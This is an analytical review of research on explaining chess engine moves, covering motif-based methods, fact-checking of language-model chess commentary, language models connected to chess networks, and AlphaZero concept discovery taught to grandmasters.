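BinProp raised the mean score of every model, although the gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be due to chance. Fable 5 went from the lowest score with direct prompting to the highest with BinProp. An earlier system that bases written commentary on concepts from a chess network scored 0.051 with Fable 5. The strategy-writing method of Cui, Ling and Ng scored 0.024, or 0.028 when the model also saw the example positions. But they designed it to tell players how to answer different replies, and reducing that advice to a yes-or-no motif may lose much of it.

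The scores are low partly because of how the test works. A program that returned true or false at random for each position would be right about half the time in each group, but the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 0.35, which is higher than any mean score in the table. Real motifs do worse because they tend to return the same result throughout a continuation. If a player is a pawn ahead in all the positives, the player is probably still a pawn ahead in the nearby negatives, in which case a motif that checks for the extra pawn scores 0. The mean scores are useful for comparing methods that produce similar kinds of motifs, but a score of 0.296 doesn't mean that 30% of the explanations are correct.

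Press and Golubev also tested perfect selection, using the test answers to pick the best of up to 24 motifs from all eight models for each position. This raised the score to 0.660. They suggest that better selection or better motifs could improve the results. But picking the best of 24 independent random programs in the same way would score about 0.60, so the 0.660 is weak evidence that the models had already found the right motif and merely failed to select it.

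A separate test supports the idea that higher-scoring motifs contain more chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluations from sets of ten motifs, with one weight per motif, and checked how often each evaluation scored the continuation of Stockfish's best move higher than that of a weaker move. Sets with higher mean motif scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66). Random programs would not pass this test, since they contain no information about who stands better. However, some correlation is to be expected, because the motif score and the agreement with Stockfish both measure how well motifs separate good continuations from bad ones.

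Much of Fable 5's result comes from one broad motif, "positional edge at level material", which raised the test score by 18.7 percentage points at the second step of the run. The motif combines piece mobility, pressure on the enemy king, passed pawns, open files, king safety and the bishop pair. It closely resembles the formulas programmers once wrote by hand for chess engines. Such a motif can be reliable because it covers so much, but telling a player that White has a "positional edge" explains very little.

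BinProp partly solves this by recording which facts made the motif true. In a game between Magnus Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, one of Opus 5's motifs was true because White attacked squares near the black king: the bishop on d3 attacked g6 and h7, and the queen on a3 attacked f8. A program turns such facts into sentences, and a language model makes them easier to read. The final text can be much more specific than the motif's name. But the test scores only the motif's true-or-false answers, so it doesn't measure whether the sentences are clear or mention the right facts.

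### What titled players preferred

Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters or International Masters, compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same model, with the methods hidden. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black.

The players chose BinProp over direct prompting in 59.9% of 232 responses, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. Press and Golubev calculated the interval by resampling both players and questions, because each player answered several questions and several players saw the same ones. Treating all 232 choices as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 54% to 66%, which would rule out an even split. The result is compatible with a strong preference for BinProp, no preference, or a very slight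 preference for direct prompting.

The players often disagreed. When two players judged the same question, they made the same choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the questions where everyone agreed, they chose BinProp in 74.6% of 71 responses, but the interval around that figure is wide, from 48.4% to 94.7%.

There is slightly better evidence that players prefer explanations with higher motif scores. They chose the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time overall (interval 49.8% to 71.5%) and 68.4% of the time on questions with at least 75% agreement (interval 51.4% to 84.0%). Only the second interval excludes an even split, and it does so narrowly. Thirteen of the fifteen players chose the higher-scoring explanation more often than the other one.

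A preference also doesn't show that a player has understood anything. The players did not have to find a move in a new position, so the study doesn't show whether an explanation was useful or merely sounded convincing.

### Limits of the motif test

A yes-or-no motif suits features such as an open file or a trapped bishop. It is less suited to a plan, where the order of moves matters, or to a trade-off, such as a better knight but a worse pawn structure for White. Several motifs can cover both sides of a trade-off but not why one outweighs the other, which was the problem with the knight on d5 and the rook on the c-file.

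The test covers only moderate advantages with a clear gap between the best move and the rest. This leaves out the many quiet positions where the second-best move is five or ten centipawns behind, which are the cases where the difference is hardest to name. The test also requires the later positions to be quiet, not the move itself, so the best move in one example is a pawn capture on d4.

Press and Golubev did not run the same test on tactical moves, so the low scores they report can't show that strategic moves are harder to explain. The models might also have given poor motifs for combinations that win a piece. A fair comparison would score both kinds of position the same way, perhaps with motifs such as "Black's queen has no safe square".

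Press and Golubev do not claim to recover the engine's own reasons. A motif may reliably accompany an advantage without causing it. Two motifs can also fit the same positions equally well, and Stockfish's network may use neither. For a player who wants to know why a move is good, this matters only if the motif is a side effect of the advantage. If White's pieces are active because Black's king is in danger, a student who learns to value the activity alone will misjudge positions where the king is safe.

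## What language models get wrong when they comment on moves

Press and Golubev's results don't show whether programs explain tactical moves better than strategic ones. One would expect them to, since a program with access to an engine can turn a short forced line into two sentences, while explaining a strategic move requires judging positions that may never arise. But mistakes about tactics are also much easier to catch. Anyone can check the comment that a move wins a bishop, but it is hard to say what would refute the comment that it "improves White's coordination". How good each kind of commentary looks therefore depends partly on what researchers can check.

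### From forum comments to chess concepts

Jhamtani and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary*, trained programs on comments players wrote about moves. They distinguished five types of comment, which S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) list in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*. A comment can describe what the move does, judge its quality, state the plan behind it, compare it with other moves, or describe the advantages and disadvantages in the position.

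The five types of comment don't separate tactics from strategy. One of S I and colleagues' examples of a plan is a capture that forks two pieces and wins the queen, while their example of a comparison concerns pawn structure. A program's scores on the five types therefore can't show whether it explains tactical or strategic moves better.

Later systems added a chess engine. In *Bridging the gap between expert and language models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from a chess program and gave them to a language model to use in commenting on a given move. They also had a language model grade commentary from 1 to 5 with the help of a human comment and engine analysis.

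Such a grader may know too little chess to notice a false statement. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) show a comment that received 4.9 out of 5 although two of its three factual claims were false. They then graded 1,948 comments in the same way. When GPT-5.4 commented without chess tools, 96.9% of its comments received a high grade for relevance, and the share was the same for those in which at least half of the checkable statements were false.

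### Checking one claim at a time

Hebbar and colleagues published their own method, ACT-Eval, in August 2026. It checks each claim against the board. The test consists of 325 pairs of a position and a move:

- 75 from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess: Move by Move*.
- 50 from annotated games of the 2026 Candidates and Women's Candidates tournaments.
- 200 from 100 positions in which players rated about 2000 are likely to go wrong. Each position appears once with the engine's best move and once with a likely human mistake.

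The models received the position and the move, and wrote an explanation for a club player. GPT-5.4 then split each explanation into single claims, and each claim into parts that a program could check. It had more than 15 tools for this, which could list the squares a piece attacks, play through a line or get a score from Stockfish.

One claim was that Qe4 centralizes the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter Black's position along the e-file. The first part was true, since the queen had moved from b1 to e4. The other two were false because the queen did not attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. A claim counts as wrong if any part of it is false.

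The part that passed is the most strategic of the three, but the tools checked only whether the queen stood on a central square, not whether it was well placed there.

The table shows the share of the explanations' checkable parts that were false and, for the 125 positions with expert annotations, how many of the experts' points they covered.

| Model | False parts, no tools | False parts, with tools | Points covered, no tools | Points covered, with tools |
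|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, had no tools and got 44.1% and 55.5% of the parts wrong. Gemini's coverage fell with tools because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing in 25 of the 125 positions. In the other 100, it covered 60.3% of the points. The versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tested date from March and April 2026. Newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 were not tested and may make fewer errors.

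Without tools, the models also had trouble telling whether the move they were explaining was good. Hebbar and colleagues measured this on 265 moves, 41 of them clearly bad and the rest clearly good. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, only five of which were bad. With tools, it criticised all 41 bad moves and only two good ones. A fluent explanation of a move's strengths from a model without an engine is therefore weak evidence that the move is good.

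### Claims that the tools can't check

Without tools, the smaller models put pieces on the wrong squares and suggest illegal moves, while the stronger ones lose track of the board several moves into a line. Tools remove most of these errors. The remaining ones are mostly tactical: a model misjudges whether an idea works, overlooks a defence, or describes a reply as forced when it isn't.

This doesn't show that the models are more accurate about strategy. Hebbar and colleagues leave purely strategic claims out of the factual score because tools can't check them. They discard remarks like "creates pressure" before the checking starts, and later exclude claims about coordination or the initiative.

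Claims about plans do count, but they pass more easily. If a comment says Black plans to push a pawn to g5 and then to g4, the software inserts a random legal White move between the two and tries up to three versions. The plan passes if it is possible in at least one of them. Players also leave out the opponent's replies when they plan in quiet positions. But a claim that a line wins a piece passes only if an engine finds no better defence. Tactical claims would therefore produce more recorded errors even if a model understood tactics and plans equally well.

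ACT-Eval also misses some of the errors it is designed to catch. Four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 judged 50 of the claims. Each player agreed with at least 83% of ACT-Eval's rejections, but with only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. The second range is rough, because the sample included only 15 accepted claims and a verdict of "mostly correct" counted as disagreement. But it suggests that the true error rates are higher than those in the table.

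### Leaving out the point of a move

A comment can be free of errors and still miss the reason for a move. To measure this, Hebbar and colleagues turned the experts' annotations into lists of points and checked how many each explanation mentioned. Claude Opus 4.7 with tools did best, at 58.3%. GPT-5.4 did the checking and was somewhat strict. In a sample of 25 explanations, it counted 33% of the points as mentioned, while two players counted between 41% and 47%.

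Models can also be vague about tactical moves. In one position, Black's queen goes from f4 to h4 with check. White's king must go to g1, because blocking the check allows mate. Black's rook then takes the bishop on g2 with check, which opens a diagonal, and after White recaptures, Black's queen takes White's queen on e7. One explanation contained this line. Another mentioned a decisive attack, an exposed king and a threatened check on h2, but not the capture that wins the queen. Hebbar and colleagues found its individual claims defensible, but it covered none of the experts' points.

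Different models left out different points. Taking the best explanation for each position raises coverage to 83.1%, and there were only four positions where every model missed every point on the list. No model reliably chose the facts that mattered, and tools did not always fix this. With tools, GPT-5.4 made less than half as many errors but covered no more of the points.

This test can't show whether some quiet moves are hard or impossible to explain, because every point on the lists is something an expert had already put into words. Hebbar and colleagues also rejected positions whose annotations offered no concrete analysis, so a quiet move that left the annotator with nothing to write would not have been in the test. Only two of the 125 positions are endgames like those Roycroft studied.

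### Short tactics and position judgement

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) separately tests some of the skills a commentator needs. Its 3,500 questions cover rules, patterns such as pins and forks, short tactics, position judgement and the meaning of comments. For short tactics, a model has to find the first move of a puzzle whose solution takes fewer than six plies. For position judgement, it has to choose whichever of −400, −200, 0, +200 and +400 is closest to Stockfish's score.

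Short tactics had the lowest average score of the five categories, 17.4%. Guessing gives 20% in position judgement and far less in the puzzles, where a model has to name one move out of all the legal ones, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that models find tactics harder than judgement.

The order is different for the strongest model in the test, GPT-5 with extended reasoning. It was better at short tactics than at judging positions, as one would expect of a person. It got 40% of the position judgements right, 97% of the questions about rules and 79.3% of all questions. To reach that total, it must have solved more than half of the puzzles, even if it made no mistakes about patterns and comments.

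These scores date from October 2025. A year later, Bhaskar and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6-Sol chose an acceptable first move in 81.9% of 1,000 puzzles. They used different puzzles and accepted any move that wasn't a clear mistake, so the result is not directly comparable with the older average of 17.4%, but it does show that the older average is a poor guide to current models.

In the questions about comments, a model is given four human comments and has to pick the one that belongs to a given move. In some versions, the wrong comments use the same chess terms as the right one or come from similar positions, so matching words is not enough. This task is still easier than writing a good comment.

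### Connecting a language model to a chess network

In the studies so far, a language model either works out the position from text or looks up facts with tools. Bhaskar and colleagues instead built QUEEN, presented in October 2026, by connecting a language model directly to a chess network. The chess network is BT5, a recent Leela network with 240 million parameters. The language model is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and little or no special training in chess.

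The chess network BT5 processes a position in 15 layers, each of which produces a set of numbers for every square of the board. The language model SmolLM3 generates text through 36 layers. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted new layers that let SmolLM3 use BT5's numbers as it generates each word. Earlier layers of BT5 feed earlier layers of SmolLM3, so SmolLM3 can use more than BT5's final result.

At first they trained only these connections and some new symbols for squares and pieces, using questions whose answers a program could check. The questions began with which piece stands on a square and ended with which captures or checks are possible after up to eight further moves. QUEEN answered 96% of the hardest group correctly. They then trained it on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, followed by seven rounds on its own combined analyses.

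The model needed the chess network to find good moves. After the training on GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations, it found an acceptable first move in 73.9% of the puzzles. A version that received the board as text instead of through the network did so in 9.7%. A version with the network but without the question training did so in 1.3%, so a strong network is of little use to a language model that hasn't learned to read it.

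The seven rounds raised the model's rating from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. Each rating comes from only 32 games, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

### Lines without mistakes

QUEEN also gives a principal variation for its recommended move. Bhaskar and colleagues checked these lines in 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 general positions from human games. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. The first two columns of results come from their study, and the last is the second divided by the first. Each cell gives the figure for tactical positions, then the figure for general positions.

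| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound | Whole line sound if first move was |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% / 97.1% | 68.8% / 66.6% | 75% / 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% / 89.0% | 66.9% / 63.0% | 81% / 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% / 86.8% | 65.1% / 61.5% | 79% / 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% / 73.6% | 35.6% / 47.1% | 67% / 64% |

QUEEN's score in the tactical positions differs by only 2.2 points from its score in the other positions, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 positions of each kind. If short forced lines were much easier to give correctly, QUEEN should have done clearly better in the tactical positions.

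All four models chose a sound first move more often in general positions than in tactical puzzles, partly because a puzzle usually has a single good first move, while a general position often has several. After a sound first move, however, they were more likely to continue without a mistake in the puzzles. This fits the idea that forced lines are easier to follow once someone has found the first move. But the lines may also have differed in length between the two groups, and longer lines give more opportunities for mistakes.

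The general positions come from ordinary games, so they include recaptures, simple threats and missed tactics as well as strategic moves. The 10-point threshold for a mistake also hides most strategic differences. By the Lichess formula, a drop from +100 to 0 loses 9.1 points, which would not count as a mistake. The choice between a knight on d5 at +40 and a rook on the c-file at +25 would not affect the result. In both groups, then, the test mainly measures whether a model avoids serious errors, many of which are tactical.

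A line without mistakes may also fail to explain the first move. In a quiet middlegame, QUEEN recommended moving the white queen to c2 to support the centre, then bringing a rook to d1 and pushing the e-pawn to e4. It advised against pushing the pawn at once because, after an exchange on e4, Black's knight can jump to g4 and attack a bishop. But in the main line White pushes the same pawn two moves later, the same exchange follows, and the knight can still jump to g4. There may well be a reason why this is less of a problem after the queen move, but the text doesn't give it, so readers would have to work out for themselves why White should prepare the push.

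### Good lines with wrong descriptions

The text about the queen move also places a black knight on f8 and calls this the knight's starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

To see how common such errors are, Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for the soundness of the moves and variations it discussed, the same as GPT-5.6-Sol. It scored only 2.76 for conceptual coherence, which covers whether terms such as "fork" and "outpost" fit the position, while GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 and Gemini's 3.30. Under the grading instructions, an explanation gets a 3 if it is generally correct but contains serious false descriptions, and a 2 if it consists mostly of such descriptions.

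A model that grades itself may favour its own style, and Hebbar and colleagues' results give reason to distrust such grades generally. But GPT-5.6-Luna also scored higher than QUEEN, at 2.94, although its playing strength was only 1822. Finding strong moves and describing them correctly seem to be separate skills, at least in these models.

QUEEN's training may explain the difference. In every round, Stockfish checked the moves, and the researchers discarded explanations whose lines were worse than before. Nothing checked the descriptions in the same way. Another language model combined three analyses into one but was told to add nothing new, so a false remark about an outpost could survive into the next round of training.

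### Verbalization debt

QUEEN plays worse than the chess network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words and call it a form of "verbalization debt", a term from S I and colleagues.

The gap may have other causes. QUEEN's rating rose from 2559 to 2697 in the last round of training, so further rounds might have narrowed the gap. SmolLM3 may also be too small to use everything the network provides. And because QUEEN writes its analysis before it names a move, an early error in the text may lead it to choose a worse move.

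S I and colleagues measured the verbalization debt more directly in September 2026, with a system called LLAMIA. It connects a 14-billion-parameter language model to BT4, an earlier Leela network. Each time the model queries BT4, it receives the recommended moves and their scores as text, and 32 blocks of numbers from the network's internal activity. A second version had the same training but received only the text. The debt is the difference in performance between the two versions.

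For commentary on whole games, LLAMIA scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the text-only version scored 0.40. A language model gave these scores, and the researchers had trained both versions to raise them, so they may not reflect how well either version explained the games. The researchers also measured how closely the wording of comments on single moves matched that of human comments. LLAMIA scored 44.0 for comments about plans and 56.6 for comparisons with other moves, while the text-only version scored 27.9 and 38.5. A correct explanation in different words would score badly on this measure.

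S I and colleagues' study with people is more informative. Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared commentary from the two versions and preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2% of 180 judgements. LLAMIA's commentary scored 1.7 points higher on insight and 1.1 points higher on accuracy. They conclude that text preserves what is happening on the board but loses much of why a move is strong.

S I and colleagues also noticed that the text-only version wrote most about moves that changed the engine's score. It exaggerated the importance of changes of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns that human commentators would ignore, and it overlooked sacrifices and quiet winning moves that hardly changed the score. LLAMIA wrote more when features such as king safety or pawn structure changed suddenly. They give no figures for this, so it is an impression from reading the commentary.

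A commentator who sees only scores can easily overlook a good quiet move. When a player finds the engine's best move, the score stays roughly the same, because it was already based on that move. The score drops only when someone plays something worse.

But this doesn't show that language itself is the obstacle. The text-only version received a list of moves, scores and variations, which contains no reasons. The comparison shows that this list leaves out something in the network that would help a commentator. LLAMIA's own commentary is ordinary prose, so any additional insight the twelve players found in it reached them in words.

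## Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's plans by example

Chess students often learn an idea from examples, without hearing a rule. A coach gives them several puzzles on the same theme and shows them the solutions. They may then solve the next one without being able to say what the puzzles have in common. If quiet engine moves are hard to explain only because nobody has words for the ideas behind them, teaching by example should still work.

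In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for plans that seemed to be missing from human games. They then taught these plans, through examples alone, to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. The work first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

### Human concepts in chess networks

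Earlier research had looked for ideas that players already know. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the numbers that each layer of AlphaZero's network produces for a position. They chose concepts that a program can calculate, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. They then looked for a weighted sum of one layer's numbers, called a linear probe, that gives the same answer. If the probe works on new positions, the layer contains the information in an easily accessible form.

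They tested 116 concepts of their own, along with the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. As training progressed, probes could predict many of these from the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. For most of them, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of a million and then improved quickly. AlphaZero's relative piece values also ended up close to those that players normally use.

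But a network can contain information it does not use. McGrath and colleagues could recover Stockfish's imbalance term from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before its outputs. The term also had almost no weight when they used Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations.

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's network and compared its evaluations with those of the older hand-written formula. In the thesis *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, which includes this work, Pálsson (2024) reports that how well a probe detects a concept correlates only moderately with how important the concept is.

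The probes also work less well in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of another strong network encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% in deeper layers, which it describes as drifting towards "alien representations". But McGrath and colleagues point out that later layers may be used to choose a move, and the network may no longer need the original concept for that. A probe can also test only for concepts that someone has already defined, so it can't show what else those layers contain.

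### Finding a plan inside the network

Schut and colleagues therefore started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of human concepts. They selected positions from its games where AlphaZero and a version rated 75 Elo points lower chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

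For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and several weaker ones. The researchers recorded a layer's numbers after every move of each line. They then looked for a set of weights, v, whose weighted sum is at least as high in the preferred line as in the weaker line at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's numbers after t plies of the preferred and the weaker line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. Minimising it sets most of the weights to zero, so that the concept depends on as few of the layer's numbers as possible. (In practice the difference has to exceed some positive margin, because a set of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.)

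Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After one ply they are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the weaker one. After two plies they are (3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 0). The first number is the same in both lines each time, and the third is lower in the preferred line after one ply but higher after two. Only the second number is higher in the preferred line both times. The weights (0, 1, 0) therefore separate the two lines, and that direction in the network is the candidate concept.

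This works for plans that increase something, such as the activity of White's pieces, but some plans are meant to prevent something, as when Deep Blue moved its bishop to e4 against Kasparov to stop Black's counterplay. For such plans, the researchers reverse the inequality and look for a quantity that stays lower in the preferred line. If a concept concerns only one player, they compare the lines at every second ply. They ignore pairs of lines with similar scores and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

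The real layers are so large that some directions will fit by accident. In a layer with 16,384 numbers, if each number were equally likely to be higher in either line, independently at each step, about 16 would be higher in the preferred line ten times in a row by chance. To reduce such accidents, Schut and colleagues also compare the preferred line with weaker lines that branch off later. That still leaves many candidates that are accidental, apply to only one position or correspond to something players already know.

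### Filtering the candidates

The researchers next test whether another network can learn the concept. They search for other positions, called prototypes, in which the same weights separate AlphaZero's preferred line from a weaker one. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the prototypes. They train the student on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. This stage rejected 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

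For the successful concepts, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of AlphaZero's normal training. Students learned less from positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's prototypes even improved their choices in random positions more than training on random positions did. Students therefore seem to learn something about strong play in general from the prototypes, as well as the particular concept.

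The last filter is meant to remove ideas that people already use. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents positions from its own games and from human games. For each set of games, the researchers find the main directions in which the network's numbers vary, then try to rebuild the concept's weights from those directions. They keep the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games give a smaller error than those from human games, however many directions they use. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this filter.

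Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in two of the later layers because AlphaZero's games appeared more varied there. In the earlier layer, positions from its games varied in 8,269 independent directions and positions from human games in 7,857. However, a direction isn't necessarily a chess idea, and this network had trained only on AlphaZero's games. The filter also measures only what people play, and a grandmaster may understand a plan but decide against it because it looks too risky.

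### Queen to c1

In one of the positions that passed both filters, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup the pieces on the queenside. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to improve the position, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

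A line that starts with the queen move can show where White's pieces go, but it can't show that Black has no better use for the extra time, or why the attack after the rook capture achieves less. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. The description fits the move, but a player couldn't use it to decide whether to continue or abandon an attack.

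They discuss two positions for another concept in more detail. In one, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move 9.Be3. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, and after Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

The variation then continues 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. The knight move uncovers an attack on the white queen, which White gives up with 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4. White has a knight, a bishop and a pawn for the queen, which is normally too little. But White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on h7.

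This explains in ordinary words much of the point of 9.Bg5, which is to provoke a weakness that makes a later sacrifice work. The variation doesn't show what happens if Black ignores the bishop or avoids the sacrifice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on Lichess, adds a simpler reason. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and push the f-pawn. That push is weaker when Black's h-pawn is on h6.

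The article questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept. It argues that players know about provoking weaknesses but may miss an important move deep in the variations or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. The queen sacrifice comes eight plies after 9.Bg5, beyond the average search depth of the masters in Gobet's experiment, so the obstacle may have been calculation. Studying a dozen positions is unlikely to improve a grandmaster's calculation much, but it could teach them which unnatural moves are worth calculating.

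In the other position, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2. Ten plies later in one variation, White pushes a pawn to b4, in front of its own king on b1, and lets Black's queen take it with check. White gives up more material to open lines and is better at the end, 22 plies after the queen move. The grandmaster had missed the idea but, after seeing AlphaZero's line, explained clearly that 21.Qd2 keeps Black's knight out of e4, protects the pawn on f4 and puts the queen on a better square in case White later pushes the b-pawn.

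Each move can therefore be explained separately, but it is much harder to say what the two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims, but this description also fits a great deal of good chess. They also found links between the concept and the known concepts of space and recapturing, but acknowledge that the common idea may not be clear. One of Roycroft's experts had the same difficulty with queen against two bishops.

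### The study with four grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* identifies the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues report the individual results anonymously.

The study had three phases:

1. The players tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
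2. They saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They tried new puzzles for the same concepts, usually four for each.

The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concept to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
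|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

All four grandmasters improved. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. For the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

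The players' comments suggest that they found the ideas good but unfamiliar. The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", but also "something new" and "not natural". Even after seeing a solution, one described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Another comment was that the positions were "very complicated".

Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero may differ from human players in how it combines ideas. It puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. Grandmasters know each of the ideas, but their experience leads them to think that some don't belong in certain positions.

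### How strong the evidence is

The study is very small, and one grandmaster accounts for five of the eleven additional correct answers. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error seems too small, because with eight increases, three ties, two decreases and a total gain of eleven puzzles, it can't be lower than about 0.32.

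With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, which still excludes zero. A simpler test gives weaker evidence, because if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten changed scores would split eight to two or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, although each player studied three or four of them. The results suggest a real improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

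Players could also improve without learning the concepts. After seeing twelve or sixteen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that in these puzzles the natural move is often wrong and a strange quiet move is often right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players are harder to influence this way because they already look for moves that aren't obvious. However, the same players had found only a quarter of the moves before the lesson, so such a hint could still have helped them a lot.

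A control group studying equally surprising AlphaZero moves, unrelated to the concepts in the final test, could have separated these explanations. If that group improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain. The researchers made a similar comparison with the student networks, but not with people, and found that the prototypes also improved the networks' play in random positions.

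Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct is also a problem because AlphaZero can strongly prefer one of two equally good moves for no chess reason. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the resulting networks in a Ruy Lopez position where many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply between 86% and 89%.

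Schut and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out lines with similar scores, but a grandmaster could still lose a point for a good alternative. A player could also find AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. The grandmasters' summaries of their thinking at each stage would help to tell these cases apart, but the researchers did not publish each player's solutions, to protect the players' privacy.

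The teaching filter also limits the conclusion. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network had been able to learn from examples, after the researchers had rejected more than 97% of the candidates. This is a reasonable way to show that some of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable, but we can't infer from the study what proportion of puzzling engine moves people could learn to understand this way. Many of the rejected candidates may not have been chess ideas at all.

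### Later work

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and recommend a larger study. Other researchers sometimes describe it more confidently. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* cites it for "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans", although the evidence for transfer comes from four people.

Related work has mostly examined networks without teaching players. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also compares pairs of lines to find the ideas behind plans, and checks for accidental patterns. Its evaluation relies mainly on interpreting the features it finds. Press and Golubev compare stronger and weaker continuations too, but their motifs are short programs that a language model can turn into sentences. Teaching the same positions with AlphaZero's lines and with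 such sentences would show whether the sentences help players learn anything more.

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Go, in which two players surround territory by placing stones on a board. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other, which they call strategic tension.

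They calculate it from an engine's predictions of who will control each point on the board. They add a stone at a random empty point, record how the predictions change for each group of stones and each contested area, and repeat this many times. This shows which parts tend to change together, and they combine these connections into one number. When the number is high, a single move can affect several fights at once.

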